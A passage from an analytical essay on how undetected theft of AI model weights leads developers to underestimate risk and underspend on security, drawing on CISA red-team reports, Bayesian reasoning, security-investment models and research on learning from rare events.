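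The team got in through a web server that the agency had failed to update, and separately by tricking an employee with a phishing message. It eventually controlled the agency's entire Windows network, including its most sensitive systems, and then entered a partner organisation. SecurityWeek reports that the agency's security centre had not identified the break-in when CISA disclosed it after five months. Because the testers ended the secrecy themselves, five months is a minimum for how long the break-in could have gone unnoticed.

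Several details make the result more striking:

- After reaching its first goals, the team deliberately began to imitate less skilled attackers, hoping that somebody would notice. Nobody did.
- The team left the system logs in place, which a real spy might not have done.
- A fault in one of the team's programs sent 8 gigabytes of data over the network in a single afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't flag it as unusual.
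- CISA promptly told its contacts at the agency about the outdated server. The agency took more than two weeks to install the update and never properly investigated the servers that the flaw had exposed, where it would have found traces of the team.

The last of these mistakes is easy to make. Updating a server keeps out new intruders but doesn't remove one who got in the week before. The agency had been told exactly where to look, but it treated the problem as an update to install rather than a reason to search for an intruder who was already inside.

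CISA blames the failure on weaknesses at the agency, which didn't collect, keep or analyse its logs well and whose defenders were hindered by bureaucracy and scattered teams. Their tools also relied too much on recognising marks of known attacks, such as particular files, and the team got around this by not using the same ones twice. The evidence was scattered, much as the German evidence about Enigma had been, so the agency had to combine records from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins to see the full extent of the break-in.

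Some of the agency's defences worked. An account management system blocked several common ways of misusing stolen credentials and forced the team to find others. This made the attack harder to carry out but no more visible, so the defenders could not have learned which of their measures had helped until CISA told them.

One exercise can't establish a detection probability, even for that agency, because a defender who catches half of all such attacks would still miss a given attack half the time. Two more tests suggest that the failure was neither unique nor inevitable.

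The first took place at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that oversees export controls. According to FEDweek's *Another Simulated Attack Finds Weakness in Agency Cyber Defenses*, the department's inspector general ran a simulated attack on the bureau's systems and found that the bureau "did not effectively detect and respond to" the activity. FEDweek calls this the latest in a series of such findings at the department and elsewhere in government.

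The other dates from August 2026, when CISA disclosed the results of exercises at two American organisations that run critical infrastructure. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that one organisation's security centre stopped the simulated intrusion within minutes, while the second organisation received alerts but largely let the attack continue. Better alarms would therefore not necessarily have helped the second organisation.

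Published exercises are not a random sample either. CISA writes them up for others to learn from, which may favour dramatic failures. But readers know that each published attack happened and whether the defenders noticed it, which no survey of discovered break-ins can offer.

### How far this applies to AI developers

None of these figures gives d for the theft of model weights. An AI developer may have better engineers than a government agency, and fewer accounts like those CISA's team found, whose passwords nobody had changed for over eight years. It also knows which files a thief would most want, and can watch a few stores of weights more closely than an agency can watch its whole network. But it may face attackers who are more capable than CISA's team and who, unlike that team, do not intend to reveal the intrusion.

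How much the size of the weights helps the developer depends on how long copying takes compared with discovering the thief. Over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours. Victims who found intruders on their own in 2025 took a median of 9 days, which would be far too late. At one megabyte per second, as in the earlier example, copying would take 23 days, so an organisation that discovers intruders in 9 days would have a good chance of interrupting it. But a spy who goes unnoticed for 122 days could copy the weights five times at that speed.

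This comparison leaves out two things that favour the defender. An intruder needs some of the dwell time to get from the first compromised machine to the weights, and a long, steady transfer may reveal the intruder. Most of the spies in Mandiant's figures probably did not need to move so much data.

CISA's team accidentally sent out 8 gigabytes in one afternoon without the agency noticing, which is a reason not to count on noticing a transfer of stolen weights. If the afternoon lasted five hours, the data moved at about 0.44 megabytes a second. At that rate, day and night, a thief could move two terabytes in about 52 days, well within the five months that the team spent in the network. The agency might have noticed weeks of such traffic, and an AI developer might have noticed the 8 gigabytes the same afternoon, but a developer can't be sure of that if it hasn't tested its own monitoring.

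Employees pose a different problem because moving data may be part of their job. In 2024, Mandiant found that North Korean IT workers mostly did the work they were hired to do, although many gained the power to change code and administer systems. In several cases in the second half of that year, workers also stole proprietary data and, after their employers discovered and fired them, threatened to publish it unless they were paid.

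## What the absence of a detected theft shows, and how it distorts spending

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. It presumably leaves out LLaMA and Miqu because both leaked from copies the companies had handed out. Developers therefore have mostly quiet years, meaning years without a detected theft, to learn from. How much a quiet year should reassure them depends on the detection probability, d. In most of the examples below, d covers one year, and the numbers in all of them are invented.

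### The chance of theft after a quiet year

Let p be the chance that someone steals a developer's weights in a given year, as the developer would estimate it before looking at that year's record, and let d be the chance that the developer detects a theft. Imagine 1,000 developers in the same position, with p at 30% and d at 10%. Thieves steal the weights of 300 of them, and 30 of those find out. The other 970 detect no theft, but 270 of them, or 27.8%, have had their weights stolen. A year without a detected theft should therefore lower a developer's estimate that its weights were stolen that year only slightly, from 30% to 27.8%.

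With d at 90%, only 30 of the 300 victims fail to find out. Now 730 developers have a quiet year and 30 of them have lost their weights, which is 4.1%. The general formula is

chance of theft given silence = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The top of the fraction is the thefts that nobody noticed. The bottom adds the cases where there was no theft to notice.

*Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives the same formula for a sensor that has returned no signal, with one more term for false alarms. That term matters if a developer treats every alarm as a theft. If its alarms go off in 10% of years with a theft and 10% of years without one, a year with no alarm gives no information about whether a theft occurred. The formula without that term applies when the developer investigates its alarms and counts only confirmed thefts.

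A developer can do this calculation correctly and still get a badly wrong answer, because it has to estimate d itself. If it believes d is 80%, it will expect only 60 of the 300 victims to miss the theft, and its answer will be 60 out of 760, or 7.9%. If d is really 10%, the right answer is 27.8%, about three and a half times as high.

Admitting uncertainty about the detection rate helps a developer estimate the chance of theft. If it thinks 10% and 80% are equally likely, it can use the average, 45%, and will conclude after a quiet year that the chance of theft is 19%. It should also trust its alarms slightly less, because quiet years are more common with bad alarms (970 in 1,000) than with good ones (760 in 1,000). The chance that its alarms are the bad kind rises from 50% to 56%.

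Under the formula, a quiet year lowers the probability that a theft occurred unless d is zero, but only slightly when d is small. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes a similar point about the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." He argues that it can't be literally true, and that the sensible reading is that absence of evidence is usually not *much* evidence of absence.

A security chief can also make the opposite mistake and treat a year without detected thefts as proof of how good the thieves are. An essay on the website Read the Sequences describes Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, reasoning this way in 1942. He took the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans as a sign that the country was being "lulled into a false sense of security". But a lack of sabotage is more likely if there are no saboteurs, so it can't be evidence that they exist.

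An argument close to Warren's does work, though. Suppose that in one year amateurs steal from 100 of 1,000 developers and are always caught, while spies steal from another 200 and never are. Before a developer knows its record for the year, the chance that it was robbed is 30%, and the chance that it was robbed by spies is 20%. If it detected no theft, it can rule out the amateurs. That leaves 900 developers, 200 of them robbed by spies, so the chance of any theft falls from 30% to 22.2%, while the chance of theft by spies rises from 20% to the same figure. The developer should feel safer overall, but nearly all of its remaining worry should be about attackers it can't detect.

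### Three reasons for a quiet year

A year with no detected theft can mean that a theft went unnoticed, that nobody attacked, or that the defences worked. The formula treats the last two as one case because the weights are safe in both, but a manager deciding on next year's budget needs to distinguish them.

Attackers could produce the same 30% chance of theft by targeting 600 of the 1,000 developers and succeeding half the time, or by targeting only 300 and always succeeding.

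| What happened | Many attacks, half succeed | Fewer attacks, all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacked | 400 | 700 |
| The defences held | 300 | 0 |
| A theft that nobody saw | 270 | 270 |
| A theft that the developer discovered | 30 | 30 |

In each column, 970 developers have a quiet year, but defences prevent 300 thefts in the first column and none in the second. If a developer removed its defences, its risk of theft would double in the first case and stay the same in the second. Unless it notices the attacks it blocks, it cannot tell from its record which column it is in.

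The right response also depends on why no theft was detected. If nobody attacked, the developer has learned little about its defences and should ask whether its next model will be a more attractive target. If the defences held, it should keep them. If someone took the weights undetected, the developer needs to find out how the thief got in before it trains its next model.

### Rare thefts and invisible ones

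Even a long record without a detected theft does not settle whether a developer's security is adequate. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of theft each year, independent of other years. If it detects every theft, the chance that it detects none in ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If it detects only one theft in ten, its chance of detecting a theft in any year falls to 0.5%, and the chance that it detects none in ten years rises to 0.995¹⁰, or 95%.

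Suppose a second developer detects every theft but has only a 0.5% yearly chance of suffering one. Its chance of going ten years without a detected theft is also 95%. The first developer suffers thefts ten times as often, but the two developers' records look the same. Another ten years of records wouldn't help tell them apart, because the yearly chance of a detected theft is p × d, which is the same for both.

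Other fields have run into this problem. According to *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, ecologists who don't allow for the animals or plants they miss estimate the chance that a species is present multiplied by the chance of detecting it. Their maps show where people are likely to find the species, which may not be where it mostly lives. For problems that residents report to their city, *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves that the number of reported incidents alone isn't enough to determine the reporting rate, since a neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them.

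Ecologists can partly correct for what they miss by surveying the same place again. If a botanist finds a plant in a pool one week and misses it the next, she learns something about how often she misses plants. *Imperfect detection biases occupancy estimates in plants* reports that single surveys for snorkelwort, a small plant that grows in pools, substantially underestimated how many pools contained it, and that extra surveys improved the estimates. An ordinary year without a detected theft doesn't give a developer this kind of repeat check, but the developer can create one by searching old records again or staging attacks whose outcome the testers know.

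Epidemiologists face the same problem. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) explains that a series of case counts generally isn't enough to estimate what fraction of cases doctors report, so that fraction has to come from another source. Dividing the count by the fraction is a simple correction for underreporting, but it doesn't help a developer that has discovered no thefts, because the result is zero whatever the fraction is.

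A count of zero detected thefts can put an upper limit on how many thefts are likely to have happened. If each theft has a 10% chance of discovery, the chance that ten thefts all go unnoticed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. For 30 thefts it is 4%. The same principle applies to searches for signals from other civilisations. By the reasoning in *Bayesian approach to SETI* (2018), a search that finds nothing can rule out only average numbers of signals much larger than one divided by the chance of detecting each. With a 10% chance of discovery, the absence of any detected theft across the AI industry would therefore be good evidence against dozens of thefts but poor evidence against five.

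Outsiders can conclude even less from the public record, since a victim that discovers a theft may keep it quiet. If half of the victims that discover a theft do so, each theft has a 5% chance of becoming public, and there is a 60% chance that none of ten thefts would become public.

### Spending according to visible losses

A security measure is worth buying, as before, if its yearly cost C is less than the expected harm it prevents, (p₀ − p₁) × L. A developer that judges by its *visible loss*, the part of the loss that it notices and attributes to theft, sees only a fraction d of this benefit. It will therefore buy the measure only if

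C < d × (p₀ − p₁) × L

Take a theft that would do $10 billion of harm, and a measure that costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3%. The true benefit is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million a year. The benefit that the developer counts depends on how many thefts it would notice:

| Detection probability | Visible benefit per year | Decision at a cost of $50 million |
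|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | Reject |
| 25% | $50 million | Break even |
| 50% | $100 million | Buy |
| 90% | $180 million | Buy |

With d at 10%, the developer saves $50 million and takes on $200 million of expected harm. The break-even value of d is C divided by the true benefit, here 50/200, or 25%. At d = 10%, a developer still buys any measure that prevents harm worth more than ten times its cost, and an inexpensive one like multifactor authentication may well pass. It wrongly rejects measures that prevent harm worth between one and ten times their cost.

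Since d differs between attackers, the developer may also choose the wrong measures. Suppose one measure cuts the chance of theft by criminals by one percentage point, preventing $100 million of expected harm, and another cuts the chance of theft by spies by two points, preventing $200 million. Each costs $50 million. If the developer would notice 80% of thefts by criminals and 10% of thefts by spies, it values the first measure at $80 million and the second at $20 million. It therefore buys only the first, although the second would prevent twice as much expected harm.

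Monitoring does worst under this rule, because good monitoring makes more losses visible. Suppose new alarms cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3% by interrupting some thieves, and also raise d from 10% to 50%. Expected harm falls from $500 million a year to $300 million, but the visible part rises from $50 million (10% of 500) to $150 million (50% of 300). Managers would see losses triple after they paid for the alarms.

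So far each measure has been a yes-or-no purchase. Estimating the effect on a whole budget requires a model in which each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. The best-known is by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, restated in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025). In this model, a company's initial expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the harm it would do. The company spends until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For two families of curves relating spending to risk, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best budget is never more than about 37% of the initial expected loss.

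A developer with a 5% chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $500 million and a spending ceiling of $184 million. If it counts only visible losses and d is 10%, it calculates an expected loss of $50 million, and its ceiling drops to about $18 million.

Those are upper limits, and the best budget may be far below them. Under one curve that fits the model, the first $10 million halves the chance of theft, $20 million cuts it to a third, $30 million to a quarter, and so on. The best budget is then about $61 million, which cuts the yearly chance of theft to 0.7%. A developer that counts only visible losses spends about $12 million and stops at 2.2%. Its budget is a fifth of the best one, rather than a tenth, because the first few million dollars buy so much protection that they look worthwhile even at a tenth of their value. The mistake raises the total of spending and expected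 harm by about $105 million a year.

### Why this is not an externality

When a theft harms people outside the company, economists call that harm an *externality*. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers wrote that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment in cybersecurity" by private companies.

Gekker and colleagues point out that a theft of weights could hurt a whole country's competitiveness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

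But a developer can ignore such harm and still notice every theft, or bear all the harm itself and notice few thefts. Go back to the measure that costs $50 million and prevents $200 million of expected harm, and suppose that in one version the developer bears only $2 billion of the $10 billion that a theft would cost. These are the benefits it would count:

| | Notices every theft | Notices one theft in ten |
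|---|---|---|
| Bears all the harm | $200 million | $20 million |
| Bears a fifth of the harm | $40 million | $4 million |

Only the developer in the top left buys the measure. The one in the bottom left has an accurate picture of theft but declines because most of the harm falls on others. The one in the top right bears the whole loss but declines because it doesn't recognize theft as the cause. For instance, its customers might leave for a rival that is secretly using its model, and it would attribute this to ordinary competition. A developer with both problems counts only $4 million out of $200 million, because the two effects multiply.

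The remedies are different too. A law that made developers pay for all the damage from stolen weights would seem to move them from the bottom row to the top. But courts can only award damages for detected thefts, so at d = 10% a developer would expect to pay for one theft in ten and would still be in the right-hand column. In principle the court could multiply the damages by ten to make up for undetected thefts, but it would need to know d. Better detection would move a developer from right to left without giving it any reason to care about harm to other people.

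### Would a rational developer correct for this?

An economist might object that no sensible company would confuse the losses it sees with the losses it suffers. If it notices one theft in ten, it can multiply its observed losses by ten. Or it can ignore its own record, estimate the chance of theft from what it knows about attackers, and compare the true benefit of security with the cost. The decision then doesn't depend on d.

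The objection is correct but incomplete. The spending rule above describes a developer that doesn't make the correction, and we need evidence to know whether real organisations behave that way. Gandal, Moore and colleagues note in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that firms often invest in security after a breach, which is one sign that some do. But even a rational developer can't make the correction without information that its own records don't contain.

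Research on corporate fraud gives an idea of how hard it is to estimate the chance of detecting a crime. Investigators see only the frauds that are caught, so the true rate of fraud is the rate of caught fraud divided by the chance that a fraud is caught. To estimate that chance, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. All of them had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short-sellers searched them for fraud.

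The study compared how often fraud came to light at these companies and at others. If it came to light three times as often under heavy scrutiny, then ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of it, and possibly less, because even heavy scrutiny may have missed some. The comparison covered only frauds that began before the scandal, so the extra attention couldn't have deterred them. It also assumed that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients, which earlier research supports.

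The best estimate was that ordinary scrutiny catches 33% of frauds, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Estimates for the four measures of misconduct ranged from 29% to 52%. These figures cover alleged fraud, because companies settle such cases before a court can decide whether anyone meant to deceive.

AI developers have nothing like this. They would need an event that made some of them search hard for old thefts while the rest carried on as usual, and enough discovered thefts in both groups to compare. There are only a few leading developers, so both groups would be small. Old thefts may also be hard to find because network logs may be gone after 90 days, whereas a company's accounts from three years ago usually still exist.

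The spending rule multiplies the benefit by d, which assumes that a theft does the same harm whether or not anyone discovers it. In the fraud study, Dyck and colleagues estimate that a detected fraud costs a company 25% of its share value and an undetected one 11%. On those figures, somebody who sees only a third of the frauds still sees about 53% of the losses. If a discovered theft of weights also costs the developer more, because of lawsuits and departing customers, then the rule exaggerates the bias. It could equally understate the bias, since an unsuspected thief can keep using the model while nobody takes precautions.

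Even with a good value for d, the developer would need to know how much a given measure lowers the chance of theft. Comparing companies that have the measure with companies that don't can give the wrong answer. In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme show how simple statistics can link more security spending to more break-ins, because companies that attract more attackers may spend more and still be broken into more often. Once studies account for each company's exposure and the threat it faces, better security is associated with fewer break-ins. Gandal and colleagues had to deal with the related problem that breaches often cause security spending.

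Theorists have studied what a rational defender should do when it can't see the attacker. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) describes FlipIt, a game that researchers at the security company RSA proposed after spies broke into the company. Two players compete for control of something like a secret key. Either can seize it at any time by spending resources, but neither learns who holds it until they make a move. A defender can change its keys regularly, as often as the threat and the effort justify, and shouldn't wait for an alarm. *Are We Compromised?*, by Pham and Cid, adds an option to check who is in control before deciding whether to act.

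FlipIt shows that defenders needn't neglect attacks they can't see, but it doesn't help an AI developer much. *When to Reset Your Keys* points out that the defender needs detailed prior knowledge about the attacker, which is hard to verify in advance. And although changing a key makes the stolen one worthless, a thief who has copied a model's weights keeps them even after the developer changes every password.

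Sometimes the developer can decide without knowing d precisely. Suppose developers pool their records and find one discovered theft in 100 developer-years, a visible rate of 1% a year (though a single case is a shaky basis for a rate). If d is between 5% and 50%, the true rate is between 2% and 20%. A measure that prevents 40% of thefts, each doing $10 billion of harm, is then worth between $80 million and $800 million a year to each developer. If it costs each developer $50 million a year, it is worth buying wherever d falls in that range. At $300 million a year, it is worth buying only if d is below about 13%.

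If no theft has been discovered, the developer can't calculate even this range and has to estimate p from other evidence. It can look at what the same attackers have taken from other industries, or ask experts what those attackers can do. But the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about this, so two rational developers that asked different experts could set very different budgets.

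## When organisations can learn security from experience, and when they cannot

A developer that can't predict which attacks it will face can instead watch where attackers strike and then spend money there. Under some conditions this works almost as well as planning ahead, though many security specialists look down on it. Those conditions mostly don't hold for the theft of model weights.

### When waiting for an attack works

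*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) compares a defender who plans with one who reacts. It models a company's systems as points joined by links. A point might represent control of a particular server, and a link a way of getting from one server to the next. The defender divides a fixed budget among the links, and each dollar spent on a link makes it more expensive for an attacker to use. The attacker picks a route, pays the cost of its links and collects the rewards at points along it, such as a database of credit card numbers.

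In each of many rounds, the defender sets its spending, the attacker sees that spending in full and chooses a route, and the defender then learns which route the attacker took. The reactive defender starts without knowing the links or what the attacker wants. After each attack, it shifts money toward the links the attacker used. Suppose each attack on a link doubles that link's weight in the budget. If the attacker has used one link three times and another once, their weights are 8 and 2, and the first link gets 80% of the money. The paper's rule reduces the multiplier as attacks accumulate, which keeps the defender from overreacting to the latest one.

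Barth and colleagues proved that, over many attacks, the attacker's average profit against this reactive defender comes close to its average profit against the best fixed plan, even if the planner knew the whole system from the start. Their formula also gives an upper limit on the gap between the two averages. In a system with ten links, where each dollar of defence on a link costs the attacker one dollar, the reactive defender does worse than the best fixed plan by at most 67% of its budget per attack after 10 attacks, 14% after 100 and 4% after 1,000.

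A reactive defender sometimes does better than a planner. If a company has ten possible targets and doesn't know which one attackers want, a planner may divide the money equally and spend only a tenth of it on the right target. A reactive defender learns from the first attack which target the attackers want.

The proof assumes that the defender can observe past attacks, for example by studying logs. It also assumes that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move its budget around without penalty. Barth and colleagues had in mind crimes like the theft of credit card numbers, which harm a company but don't destroy it.

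### Finding the weakest link one attack at a time

*The Iterated Weakest Link*, by Böhme and Moore, asks whether it might be rational for a company to let some attacks succeed. In their model, a defender protects an asset against several threats and can buy a separate defence against each. The attacker repeatedly uses the cheapest route still open. The defender isn't sure which route that is, so it risks paying for defences against attacks that would never have come.

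An invented example shows why waiting can pay. A company has five weak points, and each costs $4 million a year to close. Attackers would use only two of them, one after the other, because the other three are too much trouble. They attack once a year if a worthwhile route is open, and each attack costs the company $30 million. These are the totals over five years:

| What the company does | Spending on defences | Losses from attacks | Total |
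|---|---|---|---|
| Closes all five routes at the start | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Knows which two routes matter and closes them | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| Waits, notices each attack and closes that route | $28 million | $60 million | $88 million |
| Waits and never notices an attack | $0 | $150 million | $150 million |

The company that waits and notices suffers two attacks, but it ends up better off than the company that closes every route because it never pays for the three defences it doesn't need. It has this advantage only if it is unsure which routes matter, because otherwise it could spend $40 million and avoid both attacks. It also has to notice the attacks, because otherwise the attackers use the first route every year.

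Researchers later looked for cheaper ways to reduce the uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds a stage before a product's release in which the defender learns about its weaknesses through careful engineering, which also raises the attacker's costs. *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber* (2018) adds an insurer that shares information from claims, so that one company can learn from an attack on another. But no company files a claim for a theft it hasn't noticed, so an insurer's records also omit undetected thefts.

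### What goes wrong when the attack stays hidden

Suppose amateurs keep trying to break into a developer's login page and always get caught, while spies copy the weights through a forgotten server without ever being detected. Under Barth and colleagues' rule, a defender spends nothing on protecting an attack route until it has seen an attacker use it. The developer therefore spends its whole budget on the login page, and the server stays unprotected however often the spies return.

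A low detection rate alone wouldn't lead a defender to spend on the wrong protections. If every attack had the same 10% chance of discovery, whatever its route, the discovered attacks would be a fair sample of all attacks. The defender would still learn where to spend, but it would take roughly ten times as many attacks as if it detected them all. When the chance of detection depends on the route, a longer record doesn't correct the error, because it adds more attacks by amateurs and still none by spies.

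Discovering a thief may not be enough either. The defender in the model learns the thief's full route, but real investigators, such as Mandiant's, often can't reconstruct it. The developer then knows that its defences failed but not where to spend money to improve them.

The condition about catastrophe causes a separate problem, even for a developer that detects every theft. The reactive defender begins with no defences, so the first attack costs the attacker nothing. Suppose that, in the example of the five routes, the defender loses $10 billion in the first attack instead of $30 million. Waiting for that attack would then cost the defender a hundred times as much as closing all five routes for five years.

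The mathematical guarantee doesn't help with so few attacks. In the system with ten links, a reactive defence can't in any case do worse than the best plan by more than the whole budget per attack. The formula allows a gap of more than four times the budget for a single attack, so it rules nothing out until the sixth attack. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reactive methods are poorly suited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no "next round" in which to use what it learned.

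A developer that discovers a theft can learn from it how to protect the next model it trains, although the lesson comes too late to protect the stolen one.

The budget is also hard to change quickly. A security chief can move two engineers between projects within a week, but secure buildings take years to plan. A developer that waits for a theft before ordering them will probably have to protect its next model without them.

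Barth and colleagues' first practical recommendation is to buy monitoring tools that detect and analyse attacks. A developer that judges its security by visible losses is likely to undervalue these tools. Their model also does not distinguish between successful and unsuccessful attacks, which suggests that a developer could learn more cheaply by studying the attempts it blocks. This would help as long as the attackers it catches use much the same routes as those it misses.

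### Kind and wicked places to learn

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if feedback is absent or biased, as Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for Tuesday works in a kind environment, because she sees on Tuesday whether it rains. An emergency doctor's environment is wicked when she sends patients home, since she may never hear which of them got worse.

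In 2015 Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer defined kind and wicked environments more precisely by comparing the setting in which people gather information with the setting in which they use it. The environment is kind when the two match closely and wicked when they don't. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applied the idea to computing and urged engineers to build kind systems.

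Weight security fits this definition of a wicked environment. A developer learns from the intrusions it detects, but has to defend against all of them, including those by attackers who are good at hiding. Other parts of the same company can be kind environments. When a service goes down, customers complain within minutes, and engineers can check whether their repair worked. Managers who have learned a lot from outages may reasonably trust that experience, but then rely on it too much when they make decisions about theft.

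Another idea from psychology applies less closely here. In 1978 Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth described how people's decisions can hide the evidence that would correct them. Suppose 80 of 100 job applicants would do well, and a manager picks 20 at random. About 16 succeed, so she concludes that she is a good judge of people. She never learns that about 64 of the 80 she rejected would have succeeded too.

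The manager can't see how a rejected applicant would have done because she chose to reject them. In a hidden theft, the thief conceals the outcome from the developer, so the hiring case is only an analogy. It fits the handling of security alerts much better, because an analyst's own decision to dismiss an alert keeps her from learning whether it was real. Suppose ten of 1,000 alerts come from real intruders, and an analyst investigates 50 alerts and finds four of the ten. She learns that the other 46 were false alarms, but not that six intruders were among the 950 alerts she dismissed. If she uses the four she found to decide which alerts to investigate next, she may keep dismissing alerts like the six she missed.

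Jerker Denrell and James March described a related trap in 2001, which they named the *hot-stove effect* after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. An organisation that gets a bad result from something tends to stop trying it. If the result was bad luck, the organisation doesn't find out, because it collects no more evidence. If it was lucky the first time, it tries again and soon corrects its impression. Mistaken bad impressions therefore last longer than mistaken good ones.

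This can lead to too little security. A developer might introduce a new system for controlling access to the weights, then abandon it after watching researchers struggle with it for a month, without finding out that they would have been used to it by the third month. It can also lead to too much security. After a detected theft, the developer might ban all remote work on the weights and never discover whether a milder rule would have been safe.

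The hot-stove effect is also only an analogy for hidden theft. The cat stops learning about stoves because it avoids them, but a developer with weak security takes the same risk every day and could learn a lot from the results if it could see them.

### Learning about rare losses from a small sample

People can also misjudge the risk of rare losses, even when every loss is visible. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between two options. Half of the students read a description of each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, before choosing one to play for real money.

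One of the six problems closely resembles a decision about security. The students chose between losing 3 points for certain, which is like paying for protection, and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, in the direction expected if experience made people give rare events too little weight.

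This is largely because the students stopped early. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button, and an outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven presses. Across the problems, 78% of the students who learned from experience saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability.

In the experiment, a student who drew the loss of 32 always saw it. If only one in ten such losses had been visible, the chance of seeing none in seven tries would have risen from 48% to 93%. Hidden theft therefore worsens an error that people already make with visible losses. A developer that counts each year as one try would need seven years to learn as much as a student learned in about a minute.

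The size of the effect should be treated with caution, because only 25 students in each group faced each problem and the stakes were tiny. The gamble's expected loss was 3.2 points, compared with a certain loss of 3. The difference was worth less than half a US cent, so choosing the gamble was at most a very small mistake. The experiment is good evidence that people choose differently when they learn from experience, but it doesn't show that they would do so with billions of dollars at risk.

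Later experiments suggest that short samples are only part of the explanation. Even people who had seen a rare event as often as its probability predicts chose as if it were less likely. Telling people the odds doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In one experiment, people chose between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 points. They knew the odds and at first preferred the certain loss, but they switched to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds.

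*Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* (2016) cites earlier research which found that people take rare events more seriously when they are told the probabilities, especially if they have little experience. If this carries over to companies, a briefing on state espionage should have more effect on a new developer than on one that has gone five years without a known theft.

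### Experienced managers in a security game

Students pressing buttons are in a very different position from security managers. In *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, Jalali (2017) tested 38 professionals recruited at a conference, who had an average of 15 years' experience in computing or security, and compared them with 29 master's students who had none.

Each player ran an imaginary company for five years and tried to make as much profit as possible. Once a year, the player decided how much of the computing budget to spend on preventing attacks, detecting them and recovering from them. The company started with no protection and was always attacked five times. Since protection takes time to build, players did best if they invested early in all three areas and accepted lower early profits. Players who waited for an attack before investing made more money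 at first but much less later.

In the first version of the game, the attacks came at fixed times with fixed strength. In the second, both were random. Players had ten minutes for each version and could start again as often as they liked. Altogether they completed 1,479 runs.

Despite 15 years of work, the professionals had no obvious advantage over the students. The two groups' best scores did not differ significantly in either version, though with groups this small and scores this varied, the test might have missed a modest advantage.

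More encouragingly, Jalali reports that professionals who played more runs had higher best scores, with correlations of 0.35 in the first version and 0.32 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. He takes this as a sign that they learned to invest early. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who makes twenty attempts will tend to have a better best score than someone who makes five, even without learning anything. The students' correlations were slightly higher, at 0.39 and 0.34, but were not statistically significant.

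The professionals' learning also seems to have been narrow. The six professionals who improved fastest against the fixed attacks fell by an average of 56% in the ranking when the attacks became random, while the six students who improved fastest fell by 22%. Perhaps the professionals had fitted their spending to one series of attacks. With six people in each group, chance could account for some of the difference.

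Learning from experience was much easier in the game than it is in a real company. Every compromised system reduced profits immediately, even if the player's company hadn't detected the compromise. If 4 of its 100 systems were compromised, the company lost 20% of its profit, and the player could see the drop on a graph. Players could also replay the same five years nine or ten times. A developer whose weights are stolen may see no change in its finances, and it can't replay the year with better security. If professionals gained so little from experience in the game, they would probably gain even less from years in which thefts go undetected.

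Jalali also writes, as background, that a company has little motivation to invest in security if it detects no attacks. The game did not test this claim, because no player could go five years without a visible loss.

### Flood insurance and the fading of a lesson

Flood insurance purchases show how people use their own money to respond to a visible disaster, and how long that response lasts. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied 18 years of American flood insurance, using records of about 27 million yearly policies and 643 large floods. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy the insurance, and its price doesn't go up after a flood because the government sets rates for the whole country. A jump in purchases therefore probably means that people have become more worried.

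After a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by as much as 9% and then steadily declined. Nine years later, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The number rose and fell even though the flood gave residents very little new information. Most communities have decades of flood records, and maps show which properties are at risk. A homeowner who used all of that information would hardly change her estimate of the risk after one more flood.

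Gallagher considers two explanations for the decline. Residents may forget the flood, or they may move away and be replaced by people who didn't experience it. His data don't show which policies lapsed because a house was sold, but purchases returned to normal faster in communities whose populations were growing. A young company that hires quickly resembles a growing town. Three years after a break-in, many of its managers may be people who joined later and know of it only from training.

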